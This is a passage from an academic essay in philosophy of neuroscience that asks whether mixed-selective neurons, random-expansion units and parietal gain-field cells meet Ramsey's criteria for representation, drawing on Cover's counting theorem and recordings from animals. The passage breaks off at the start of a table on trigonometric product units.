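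It is also hard to show that the unit has the function of indicating the conjunction. On Dretske's account, it has that function only if learning connected it to some behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a mixed unit is one of several hundred feeding a readout, and learning adjusts each weight to reduce the readout's errors. The unit may get a large weight because it helps to separate two of the conditions, while other units cancel its unwanted effects in the rest. The unit is then useful, but its usefulness does not depend on its being active in exactly those three conditions. Rupert's requirement that a detector guide behaviour towards the thing it represents is no easier to meet, because no behaviour is directed at an arbitrary list of conditions.

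Other conjunctions matter to the animal. In the tone task, the XOR unit is active exactly when the correct choice earns a small reward. If its activity made the animal less willing to work for the reward, the unit would have a plausible function. Activity on a large-reward trial would then be a recognisable mistake, because the animal would give up too easily. The macaques that Dang and colleagues trained had to look at the second square only if it appeared in a different location from the first, so they could not have done the task without responding to a relation between two variables.

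For conjunctions like these, the objection is about as strong as it is for AN2. The unit has a use and a target that can be named, but Ramsey can still ask whether it does more than relay an effect. An experimenter could reward the two choices equally in every block without changing the unit's responses to the tones and block cues. The unit would then be as sensitive and specific to the conjunction as before, although the conjunction would no longer matter to the animal. The unit's covariation with a task-relevant conjunction therefore cannot be what makes that conjunction a better candidate for representation.

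### Linear recoding

Many neuroscientists would reply that the population is the representational vehicle, so a single mixed unit need not represent anything by itself. The unit may be uninterpretable on its own while the population pattern makes x, y and their combination available to any readout that uses them.

A mathematical argument supports this reply. It compares two populations of three noiseless units. Population A consists of a unit for x, a unit for y and the AND unit. Population B consists of a unit for x, the sum unit and the XOR unit. A readout has to respond only when x and y are both 1. In A, it can copy the AND unit. In B, which has no AND unit, it can subtract half the XOR unit's activity from half the sum unit's.

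| Condition (x, y) | Population A (x, y, AND) | Population B (x, sum, XOR) | Readout from A | Readout from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same is true of every linear readout and every invertible recoding, that is, every linear change to the activities that another linear change could undo. Let r now be the list of a population's firing rates and w the list of a readout's weights, so that the readout receives w·r. Recode the activities as r′ = Mr, where M is an invertible matrix, and change the weights to w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

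w′·r′ = wᵀM⁻¹Mr = w·r

The readout neuron receives the same total input as before, although every unit may now respond differently, so its output is unchanged even if it applies a threshold to that total. Linear readability therefore cannot single out the units as vehicles. A combination that is linearly readable from a population with a unit for it is just as readable from a recoded population without one.

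*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) proves a more restricted version for deep networks. It divides a network's activity into blocks and allows only recodings that keep the blocks separate. These recodings preserve each block's contribution to the output, as well as the total, but they can change the contributions of single units. In population A the AND unit supplies all of the readout's input, while in population B two units supply it together, and neither is active only in the condition that the readout detects.

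Something similar may happen in brains, where the responses of single neurons can drift over time. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) offers a mathematical framework in which the variables a network computes stay stable while the activity of individual cells changes.

### What can single out a unit

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, agree that rotating, rescaling or reordering the units leaves the computation as a whole unchanged. They argue, however, that real neurons are not arbitrary coordinates, because a few biological facts favour some arrangements over others.

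Firing rates cannot be negative, so a unit equal to x − y would need a raised baseline to avoid a rate of −1 when only y is 1. This constraint rules out neither A nor B, because all their rates are zero or above. Energy use favors A if it grows with the square of the firing rate. Averaged over the four conditions, the summed squares are 1.25 in A and 2.5 in B. If B's rates are scaled down so that both populations have the same total variance, B still uses over a third more energy.

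*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) combines these two facts in a theorem about neurons whose rates are weighted sums of several task factors plus a baseline. The theorem holds the population's total variance fixed. A neuron that mixes factors needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate from falling below zero when all the factors lower it at once. If the neuron weights two factors equally, this baseline is √2 times that of a pure neuron with the same variance, so its square is twice as large. The population therefore uses the least energy when each neuron responds to at most one factor.

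The theorem covers only linear codes, so it does not apply to units with an interaction term. Whittington and Dorrell add that the most energy-efficient code is pure only when the factors' values combine freely enough. Without these limits, the theorem would suggest that brains should contain few mixed neurons, contrary to recordings outside the primary sensory areas.

Whittington and Dorrell also describe a case in which economy favours conjunctive units. A network with one hidden layer of threshold units has to learn the XOR of x and y, but each input includes a third number that also separates the two answers. If the separation is large, the network learns to use the third number and needs only two hidden neurons. If it is small, the network solves XOR with four neurons, one for each combination of x and y. Whittington and Dorrell show that differences in energy use can produce this switch.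 A researcher could tell which method the network had learned by looking at the hidden neurons one at a time.

Whether such constraints pick out a unique set of units depends on the case. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which non-negative rates force every optimal network to contain the same neurons, though perhaps in a different order. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives a counterexample, a network of four threshold units that takes in two numbers and reproduces them. The units' preferred directions in the plane of possible inputs are 90 degrees apart. Rotating these directions and the readout weights together does not change the output for any input, but it can turn a network in which each unit responds to only one of the two numbers into one in which, after 45 degrees, every unit responds to both.

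Noise also breaks the equivalence between populations, though which population gives the less noisy readout depends on the task. If every unit has independent noise of the same variance, a readout for "both x and y" has half as much noise variance in B as in A, but a readout for x − y has two and a half times as much. Wiring matters too, because axons run from individual neurons and take up space. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect similarly tuned neurons to be close together in brains that save space.

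These facts give good reasons to treat a neuron as a real part of the mechanism, and its tuning as evidence of how the mechanism works. Ramsey can accept both points. A firing pin is a real part of a gun, and an engineer could learn a lot about the gun from the pin's shape. Researchers can likewise work out a network's method from its hidden units, but this does not show that anything in the network uses those units as representations.

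### Vehicles without separate parts

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues that mixed selectivity undermines a common view of how brains represent. This view, which he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", holds that each content in a computation has its own physical part of the brain and that the causal steps between these parts match the steps of the algorithm. His example is the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation.

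His main evidence is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched dots that varied in colour and direction of motion, and a cue indicated which of the two should determine where they looked. Most of the recorded prefrontal cells responded to several of the task's variables. Mante and colleagues looked for directions in the space of population activity that corresponded to motion, colour, context and choice. Both motion and colour changed the population's activity whatever the cue, but only the feature the cue had made relevant moved it steadily towards one choice or the other. An artificial network trained on the same task behaved similarly.

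Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the input, which varies in two ways, and another for the context. Burnston asks why the system does not have separate vehicles for motion and colour, or a single vehicle for all three variables. Because the same cells contribute to all three, he sees no privileged way to divide them.

Burnston still holds that there are vehicles. On his proposal, a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in those contents has distinct effects on the system's dynamics, and those effects lead the system to perform its task. The vehicles can overlap completely in space. This works well for linear recoding, because motion and colour would still have distinct effects on the dynamics even if every unit's tuning changed. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, draws a related distinction between the ways a medium can vary and the variations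 that affect the operations using it. A readout with fixed weights is sensitive to only one direction in the space of population patterns, and for that readout, the direction is a better candidate for the vehicle than any unit.

Population analysis can also show that a clear correlation in single cells is a by-product. Burnston describes a study by Laurence Hunt and colleagues of monkeys choosing between options with different costs and benefits. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing options, seemed to track the value of the chosen option. But activity across the whole population rose faster on high-value trials, and once the researchers accounted for this, chosen value explained nothing more about the cells' firing. Burnston grants that one could say the cells tracked value through the speed of the rise, but he replies that this would not give them a separate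 causal role in computing value.

Burnston thinks his account partly meets the job description challenge, but its two conditions are too weak. Consider a hot tap and a cold tap that feed one spout. Each tap affects both the temperature and the flow of the water, so both quantities are mixed. The two taps have distinct effects, and those effects make the plumbing do what it was designed to do. Few people would say that the water in the spout represents the positions of the taps. Burnston also appeals to a structural mapping between population patterns and the task's variables, but temperature and flow also vary systematically with the taps. He would need to say what the brain does with its mapping that the plumbing does not. He claims only a limited realism, about states that remain closely tied to the environment.

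In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace doubts that neuroscientists can currently identify vehicles. Her example is engrams, the lasting changes in the brain that are supposed to store particular memories. Researchers have proposed molecules, synapses and groups of neurons as the physical basis of engrams. Mace argues that the boundaries of each candidate are unclear, so adding a few neurons to a group could give either a better estimate of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. She also argues that intervening on one candidate usually alters the others, which makes it hard to tell which of them does the representing. Describing the candidates more coarsely, for instance by the percentage of cells active in a region, eases the boundary problem. But that description leaves out which cells and synapses were involved, so the rival candidates remain.

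The same difficulties arise for mixed-selective populations, where the set of recorded neurons depends largely on where the electrodes went. Mace stresses that the indeterminacy is in our knowledge, and she recommends pragmatism about vehicles. When a commenter asked what the word "representation" added to her causal criteria, she agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation. She said that talk of representation helps researchers connect that organisation to things outside the system. She thereby concedes much of what Ramsey argues, though he would probably add that a causal mediator can also be connected to outside things.

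A more recent proposal by Burnston and Tomás Ryan (2026) places even less weight on the single neuron. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Burnston and Ryan argue that the debate went wrong by assuming that neurons encode information in their spikes and that this is fundamental to representation. They take talk of neural representation as a commitment to "latent structures" that govern the behaviour of the whole organism and could take many physical forms. If they are right, we may learn almost nothing about what the brain represents from a mixed unit's tuning. But a structure that governs behaviour could be just a set of dispositions, which Ramsey classes as tacit know-how rather than representation. To meet his challenge, the structure would have to govern behaviour in a more specific way, perhaps as a model that the organism can consult.

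### Whether the population answers Ramsey

Ramsey's question mostly remains when we move from single units to the population. The argument about guaranteed covariation applies to population patterns too, and with more force. Population A has a different pattern in each of the four conditions, so its sensitivity and specificity to the pair (x, y) are both 1. The four patterns do not lie in a plane, so a linear readout can divide them into two groups in every possible way. There are seven such divisions: by x, by y, by whether x and y differ, and by whether each of the four conditions holds. If being decodable were enough for representation, the population's three units would represent all seven divisions, even if the animal never used any of them.

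Pohl and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a decoder, which is a model that infers a feature from a neural response. One is to measure how much information the response carries, which favours flexible decoders such as deep networks. The other is to model how the brain reads the population. Researchers doing this often use only linear decoders, because a single downstream neuron could perform the same operation. This second use is closer to what Ramsey asks for, but a successful linear decoder shows only that a neuron could read out the feature, not that any neuron does. Even if one does, its input is still only a weighted sum that pushes it over a threshold, and Ramsey can ask whether that sum functions as a representation or only as a causal link, like the firing pin in a gun.

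Unlike a single unit, whose firing rate at any moment can only be higher or lower, a population has many patterns of activity. These patterns can resemble one another to different degrees and follow one another in a regular order, so the population could contain something like the inner models that Ramsey accepts as representations. But *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has yet observed such map-like or model-like structures in neural activity, at any scale of space or time.

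## Random expansion and what its units contribute

In random expansion, a few inputs feed many units through fixed random connections, and only the readout learns. Because the units respond to many different combinations of the inputs, the readout can learn tasks that it could not learn from the inputs alone. A population can therefore be useful to a readout without having a map-like structure. Random expansion is probably the best-developed account of what arbitrary mixed units are good for. It also makes Ramsey's question harder to avoid, since neither learning nor a designer determines what any of the units responds to.

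Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that brains need units with more than one use. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. Fusi and colleagues conclude that many prefrontal and parietal neurons are "multitaskers", which behave differently in different contexts as if they belonged to several groups.

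### A readout that learns XOR

The inputs carry the task's variables, such as x and y. Each unit in the middle layer applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the inputs, with fixed random weights. The readout takes a weighted sum of the inputs and the middle units, adds a constant called the bias, and answers yes if the total is above one half. When the readout answers wrongly, a learning rule adjusts its weights and bias. The engineer Thomas Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, notes that the standard training procedure finds weights that work in a finite number of steps, if such weights exist.

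With x and y alone, suitable weights do not always exist. A readout with a bias can produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort the four conditions into yes and no, but not XOR or its opposite. For XOR, the total w₀ + w₁x + w₂y would have to be above one half in (1, 0) and (0, 1) and at or below one half in (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first two totals would then have a larger sum than the last two. But both sums equal 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, whatever the weights are.

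Adding the AND unit, h = xy, lets the readout compute XOR as x + y − 2h, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the conditions (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

Random weights can easily produce a suitable unit. A binary unit with a single threshold can show the same 14 response patterns as the readout. In eight of them, the unit is active in exactly one or three conditions, and its interaction term is 1 or −1. In the other six, it is always on, always off, or tracks x or y alone. If each random unit had an even chance of showing one of the eight useful patterns, the chance that none of ten units would show one would be less than one in a thousand.

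Real neurons may have further ways to acquire such responses by chance. Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, calculated how often inputs from several groups of co-active neurons would land close together on one neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. Neighbouring inputs can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread out. Using connection statistics from the rat hippocampus and cortex, they estimated that inputs from three or four groups would land close together on at least 10 neurons in a population of 100,000. Selective firing in these neurons depends on strong dendritic effects and low background activity. Somashekar and Bhalla describe the outcome as "representation of arbitrary input combinations", although the neuron differs from others only in where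 its connections happened to land.

### Cover's count

The numbers 14 and 16 are instances of a general formula that is usually named after Cover, though he credits the proof to earlier work, including that of the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Let p be the number of conditions and N the number of adjustable weights, counting the bias as one. Then the number of sortings that a linear readout can make is

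C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p − 1, 0) + B(p − 1, 1) + … + B(p − 1, N − 1)]

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With x, y and a bias there are three weights, so C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Adding h makes four, and C(4, 4) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one condition at a time. A sorting of the first p conditions that the readout can make becomes two sortings if the boundary between yes and no can pass through the new point without changing the sorting, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Otherwise, the existing sorting determines the new point's side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(p, N − 1) sortings split in two. Therefore C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

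The formula requires the points to be in general position. With a 1 placed in front of each point for the bias, any N of them must be linearly independent. For x and y, this means that no three of the four conditions lie on a line, which is true of the corners of a square. When a unit with responses r is added to the readout, the four points must not lie in a plane, so the determinant of the four rows (1, x, y, r) must be nonzero. That determinant is r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0), which is the interaction term d. The added unit therefore supplies the missing dimension exactly when it is nonlinearly mixed.

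Cover allowed the readout's inputs to be any measurements of the pattern, including products of simpler ones. His count of the sortings a readout can make depends on the number of measurements and on whether the points are in general position, but not on what each measurement is about. He also found that a readout with N weights can make half of all possible sortings of 2N conditions, so its natural capacity is two conditions per weight.

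### Replacing one unit with another

The AND unit has no special role in learning XOR. A NOR unit, which is active only when x and y are both 0, serves equally well if the readout computes 2 − x − y − 2h. More generally, if a unit's responses are r = a + bx + cy + dxy and d is not zero, then

XOR = 2a/d + (1 + 2b/d)x + (1 + 2c/d)y − (2/d)r

The table below gives the readout each of four units needs. The last two columns show what happens if the unit replaces the AND unit after learning, while the readout keeps the weights of x + y − 2h.

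| Unit h | Readout relearned for XOR | Total with the old weights in (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x + y − 2h | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| NOR | 2 − x − y − 2h | −2, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| x without y | −x + y + 2h | 0, −1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| XOR | h | 0, −1, −1, 2 | 3 |

The second column seems to support Ramsey. An engineer could have installed any of these units before learning, and the network would have become equally good at the task. If units that respond to different conditions do equally well, what a particular unit responds to does not seem to explain the network's success. The explanation requires only that d is not zero, which is true of both the AND and NOR units even though they are never active in the same condition.

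A defender of representation can reply that explaining why the network was able to learn XOR is different from explaining why it now gives the right answers. Any interaction will do for learning XOR, but the trained network's answers depend on how this unit responds and on the weight that learning has given it. For example, if someone swaps the AND unit for the NOR unit without retraining, the network wrongly answers yes when x and y are both 1. Swapping in the XOR unit, which is the most obviously relevant to the task, produces wrong answers for three of the four inputs.

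The reply is correct about the causal facts, but it doesn't establish that the unit represents anything. A locksmith can fit a lock to a key of almost any shape. Only that shape will then open the door, and the shape explains why the door opens, but the key doesn't represent anything to the lock. Dretske would add that learning recruited the unit because of what it indicates. In this example, though, learning set the unit's weight to −2 because the total would otherwise be too high when x and y are both 1. Ramsey disputes whether that kind of correction counts as using the unit to indicate a condition.

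The substitution argument does not settle the matter for Ramsey either. Words are representations even though English speakers could have used a different sound for dogs. But replacing one word with another changes the sound and keeps the subject matter, whereas replacing the AND unit with the NOR unit changes the condition to which the unit responds, which is the obvious candidate for its content. Every replacement preserves the range of totals that the readout could form from the bias, x, y and the unit together. This suggests that if anything here has a content that explains the network's success, it is more likely to be the population, or the total that the readout computes, than the added unit.

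Noise limits how interchangeable the units are. The formula multiplies the unit's activity by 2/d, where d is the interaction term, so random fluctuations affect the readout ten times as much when d is 0.1 as when d is 1. A unit with a very weak interaction still makes XOR possible in principle, but noise makes the readout of little practical use.

### Evidence from monkeys and mice

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) provided the best-known evidence that brains benefit from such units. They reanalysed prefrontal recordings from two monkeys that had to remember two different images, drawn from a set of four, and the order in which they appeared. In a "recall" block, the monkey then saw three images and looked at the two it had seen before, in the right order. In a "recognition" block, it released a bar if a new sequence matched the old one. Two tasks, four possible first images and three possible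 second images make 24 conditions.

There are 16,777,216 ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. If neurons only added up the effects of the task, the first image and the second image, a readout would have eight independent quantities to work with, including the bias. By Cover's formula, it could then make at most 781,312 of these sortings, less than 5 per cent. Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the number of sortings a linear classifier could make using the recorded activity, and found the dimensionality was much higher than purely specialised responses would allow.

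They also asked whether information about a variable depends on neurons that prefer one of its values. To test this, they altered the data so that each neuron's average activity no longer differed between, for example, the recall and recognition tasks. A decoder using linear readouts could still recover the variable from the population. No single weighted sum could separate the two tasks perfectly, because if every neuron has the same average in both tasks, so does every weighted sum. But a decoder can identify particular combinations of task and images, then infer the task from them. The result shows how much information mixed responses carry together, but not whether anything in the monkey's brain extracts it this way.

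The link with behaviour matters more for whether mixed-selective units are representations. When the monkeys made errors, dimensionality fell, although a decoder could still identify the images about as well as on correct trials. Rigotti and colleagues traced the fall to the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses, as one would expect if the monkeys relied on interactions to do the task. But this is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could both weaken the interactions and cause the error. Dang and colleagues looked for a similar change in single neurons and did not find one, though they had few neurons and few error trials.

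*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports a more direct comparison in mice. Each mouse saw a sample cue and later a test cue, and the XOR of the two determined the direction of the reward. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 per cent less information about this combination on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, which makes it less likely that the errors came from inattention.

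The drop supports the view that the mouse uses information about this combination, which determines where its reward is. The table above shows hypothetical changes to the activity of individual mixed units, but neither experiment made such changes.

### Why random connections do not fully explain prefrontal responses

If random connections alone produced the responses in prefrontal cortex, the neurons would be like the units in the smallest case, whose tuning is an accident. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, using recordings from the same image-sequence task. They kept the 90 neurons with enough spikes and enough trials in every condition. Of these, 77 responded to at least one single variable and 46 had at least one significant interaction. Only one neuron had an interaction without responding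 to a single variable. The analysis tested four interaction terms at the 5 per cent level, so if the tests were independent, about 17 of the 90 neurons would have had at least one significant interaction by chance, well below the 46 observed.

Some of the responses did not correspond to anything the monkeys needed to remember. The most common selectivity, found in 59 neurons, was for the type of task, but the monkeys could tell which task they were doing from what appeared on the screen at the end of the trial. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have kept track of the task to judge how much effort to make. That may be right, but it shows how easy it is to find a use for a response after observing it.

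Their model connected each artificial "prefrontal" unit to about a quarter of the input units, with random weights. They matched its noise and other parameters to the data from real neurons, but the random model still produced significantly less mixed selectivity than the monkeys' neurons had. Adding a simple form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, raised the model's mixed selectivity to the level in the data. Each unit's strongest groups of inputs became stronger, and its other inputs became weaker so that the total weight stayed the same.

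Lindsay and colleagues explain the improvement with a unit that receives inputs for two variables, each with two values. Each variable has two input weights, and the difference between them is Δ₁ for one variable and Δ₂ for the other, where Δ₁ is the larger. The unit has a pure response, to a single variable, if its threshold lies within a range of width Δ₁ − Δ₂. It has a mixed response, to a conjunction, if the threshold lies within either of two ranges of width Δ₂. Noise acts like a shift in the threshold, so a response with a wider threshold range can withstand more noise. Mixed responses are therefore more robust than pure ones when Δ₁ is less than twice Δ₂, but with normally distributed random weights, Δ₁ is more than twice Δ₂ about 59 per cent of the time. Hebbian learning tends to bring the two differences closer together, so more mixed responses survive.

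An earlier model by the same group produced a similar result by moving connections instead of changing their strength. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) predicted that fitting the neurons would require more rewiring as an animal got better at the task.

These results weaken the substitution argument as a description of prefrontal cortex, because learning seems to have changed the units themselves as well as the readout. They do not show that learning selected units for what they indicate. The rule in the 2017 model depends only on the strength of a unit's inputs, not on rewards, errors or what would help the readout, so it makes mixed responses more reliable whether or not they are useful. A nearly unmodified random network can also have many interactions. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural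 Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016), 99.9 per cent of the 1,000 units in a network with fixed random recurrent connections had a significant interaction between two task variables. The amount of mixing that a random model predicts evidently depends on how the model is built, so we cannot tell from a count of mixed neurons alone how much learning has shaped them.

### Random wiring in the fly

The mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly brain, is the clearest biological example of something like random expansion. About 50 types of projection neuron carry odour signals to roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells, which pass their signals to a few output neurons. Learning can change how the fly responds to an odour. Researchers traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that each received a different, apparently random combination, with no visible organisation by odour preference, anatomy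 or developmental origin.

Later, more complete wiring maps revealed some structure in these connections. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, used electron microscopy to test whether the connections are random. According to the review *Drosophila olfaction* (2022), projection neurons that carry signals about food-related odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. In the smaller visual part of the mushroom body, Kenyon cells sample randomly from their available inputs, but those inputs come from only 469 of the fly's 7,851 visual projection neurons, according to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024).

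This difference affects whether the cells count as representations. A Kenyon cell that pools several food odours has something it could plausibly represent, and perhaps an evolved function. A cell that combines whichever inputs happened to reach it has no plausible target or evolved function, even if learning later makes its activity useful.

Experiments on flies also come close to testing the substitution argument. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* that flies can learn to associate artificial, randomly composed patterns of input with an outcome. The pattern need not match any odour in the fly's environment. As in the XOR network, a wide range of patterns would work before learning.

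Sometimes the units can differ between animals without any relearning. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied why output neurons respond to odours in similar ways in different flies, although the Kenyon cells that feed them respond differently. They found that the similarity comes from many Kenyon cells converging on each output neuron and does not require learning. This limits the defender's reply about swaps. Replacing the only mixed unit in a tiny network causes errors, but replacing one of many hundreds may make almost no difference, because no single cell contributes much to the sum.

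### The costs of separating everything

When a readout can learn any sorting of the conditions, training it on some of them may not determine its answer in a new one. Four conditions are enough to show this. If a readout with only x, y and a bias has learned to answer no in (0, 0) and yes in (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has to answer yes in (1, 1), even without training there, because answering no would require it to compute XOR, which it can't do. Once the readout also has the AND unit, the same training no longer determines its answer in (1, 1). Cover made the general point in 1964 that, when answers are assigned at random, a linear readout needs a large number of training examples relative to its number of weights before they usually determine its response to a new one.

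Kaufman and colleagues describe the same drawback in the tone task. If neurons respond to pitch and block in a purely additive way, a readout trained to identify pitch in one kind of block will also work in the other. With nonlinear mixing, the effect of pitch on the neurons changes between blocks, so the readout may need retraining. An animal that had to learn every combination from scratch would gain little from a brain that could, in principle, distinguish them all.

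Omri Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this trade-off in 2013. In their model, randomly connected units have to respond differently to similar combinations of inputs (discrimination) but consistently to noisy versions of the same combination (generalisation). The fraction of combinations that activate each unit controls the balance. At one extreme, each unit responds to a single combination, which keeps the combinations as separate as possible, but little of what the readout learns about one carries over to another. When each unit responds to more combinations, similar inputs activate more of the same units. In the realistic cases Barak and colleagues examined, the best fraction was close to one tenth.

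That figure helps to explain why evolution might favour a particular threshold. It doesn't determine which tenth of the combinations a given unit should respond to, and many different random choices work about equally well. So in the model, a unit's sparseness has a clear purpose of a kind that its particular tuning lacks.

### Mixing as protection against noise

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, propose a different benefit that does not depend on learning new tasks with a linear readout. They consider stimuli with K features, each taking one of n values, and populations in which every neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. The neurons are pure when O is 1, and each responds to one complete stimulus when O equals K.

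For two features with two values each, both kinds of population need four neurons. In the pure population, two neurons are active for every stimulus (one for shape and one for colour, say). In the mixed population only one is active. The patterns for two stimuli that differ in one feature are equally far apart in both populations, but the mixed population uses half as much energy, measured as the sum of squared firing rates. In general,

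(smallest distance between patterns)² / energy = 2O/K

so for the same energy, more mixing moves the most similar patterns further apart. Noise is then less likely to turn one pattern into another. Johnston and colleagues calculated that mixed populations often make orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure ones with the same number of spikes. They also found mixed selectivity in brain recordings where it did not make any behaviourally useful linear readout possible, which random expansion would not explain.

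This benefit requires more neurons. With six features of ten values each, a pure population needs 60 neurons, one that mixes features in pairs needs 1,500, and a fully mixed one needs a million. Kaufman and colleagues add that nonlinear mixing can also make a code more sensitive to noise, because a modest change in firing rates may correspond to a very different condition. Whether mixing helps depends partly on how the brain reads out the population's activity.

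Johnston and colleagues point out that rotating the whole set of patterns, which is one kind of linear recoding, preserves the distances between them. The population would then resist noise as well as before, even if no neuron were reserved for any one combination. A mixed unit may therefore contribute in roughly the same way as the check digit on a barcode. That digit is calculated from all the others and helps a scanner catch reading errors, but it does not identify a further feature of the product.

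## Parietal gain fields and basis functions in reaching and looking

The best-understood conjunctive neurons are in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. They combine where a target's image falls on the retina with where the eyes are pointing. Both variables have names, and an animal has an obvious reason to combine them, so if any conjunctive units represent something, these are good candidates.

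Suppose a cup's image falls 30 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze while the eyes point 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The cup is then 50 degrees to the right relative to the head. If the person looks directly at the cup, its image moves to the centre of the retina, but the hand must still reach to the same place. If x is the target's position on the retina and e is the position of the eyes in the head, the target's position relative to the head is a = x + e. Neuroscientists call this conversion from one frame of reference to another a coordinate transformation. Reaching also requires the position of the head on the body and the angles of the arm's joints. Looking at the cup is simpler because x alone determines how far the eyes must turn.

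*Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions* (Pouget and Sejnowski, 1997) explains why the brain's problem is harder than adding two angles, which needs no interaction term. Each early visual neuron responds to a limited patch of the retina, its receptive field, with a bell-shaped response that peaks at the centre of the patch, rather than supplying x as a number. Some neurons in other areas have similar bell-shaped responses to positions relative to the head. A bell-shaped function of x + e cannot be written as a function of x plus a function of e, so no weighted sum of the responses of separate retinal and eye-position neurons can produce it.

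### Gain fields in area 7a

According to *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation*, Richard Andersen and Vernon Mountcastle first showed in 1983 that parietal neurons combine visual input with eye position. The monkeys kept their heads still and either held their gaze at a set angle while a spot flashed, or looked around freely while targets flashed at random. In both conditions, eye position affected the responses of light-sensitive neurons in area 7a of the parietal cortex.

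Andersen, Greg Essick and Ralph Siegel followed this up in 1985. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, reports that 15 per cent of the cells in their sample responded only to eye position, 21 per cent responded to retinal position regardless of eye position, and 57 per cent combined the two.

To measure the combination, experimenters usually have the monkey look at nine points in turn and move the test spot along with its gaze, as NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?* describes. The spot then always lands on the same part of the retina, so any change in the response must come from the eyes' position. A typical neuron responds most strongly to the same retinal location throughout, but the size of its response changes. This scaling of one response by another variable is called a gain field. Andersen and colleagues (1990) found it in both area 7a and the neighbouring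 lateral intraparietal area (LIP). It affected responses to light, activity while the monkey remembered a target, and activity linked to saccades, the eyes' rapid jumps between points.

Adding eye position to a neuron's visual response would move the whole tuning curve up or down, whereas multiplying the response by it would change the peak most and rates near zero hardly at all. The evidence for multiplication that Pouget and Sejnowski reviewed was clear but not extensive. Andersen's group had mapped complete tuning curves at several eye positions for only seven cells, and multiplication gave the best fit for each. In a larger sample with less detailed measurements, 43 per cent of the cells fitted multiplication and not addition, and another 28 per cent seemed to involve something more complicated. Pouget and Sejnowski concluded that at least 71 per cent of the cells had a nonlinear interaction.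 The data on the rest fitted either addition or multiplication.

David Zipser and Andersen then asked in 1988 what such cells might be for. They built a network with 64 inputs for the position of a spot on the retina, 32 inputs for eye position, and a layer of hidden units between these and the output. Backpropagation adjusted the connections until the output gave the spot's position relative to the head. By then the hidden units had come to resemble the cells in area 7a. Shagrir gives the formula for their activity:

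p = (k·e + b) × exp(−|r − r₀|² / 2σ²)

Here r is the spot's position on the retina, r₀ is the centre of the unit's receptive field and σ is the field's width. The term in brackets is the gain, which rises steadily as the eyes move in the direction k.

Zipser and Andersen trained the network only on its inputs and outputs, so the resemblance suggests that gain fields are a natural way to solve the problem. The resemblance is weaker evidence about what the brain does next. The network's output units responded to head-centred position wherever the eyes pointed, and Shagrir notes that it is debatable whether the brain has such cells.

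### An exact example

Trigonometry provides a case in which products of this kind give exactly the right answer. For any two angles,

cos(x + e) = cos x cos e − sin x sin e

sin(x + e) = sin x cos e + cos x sin e

Let each product be the activity of one unit, a function of retinal position multiplied by a function of eye position. The table shows the activity of the four units when the person first notices the cup (x = 30, e = 20) and after the eyes have moved to it (x = 0, e = 50).

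| Unit | Activity at x = 30, e = 20 | Activity at x = 0, e = 50 | Weight for cos(x + e) | Weight for sin(x + e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
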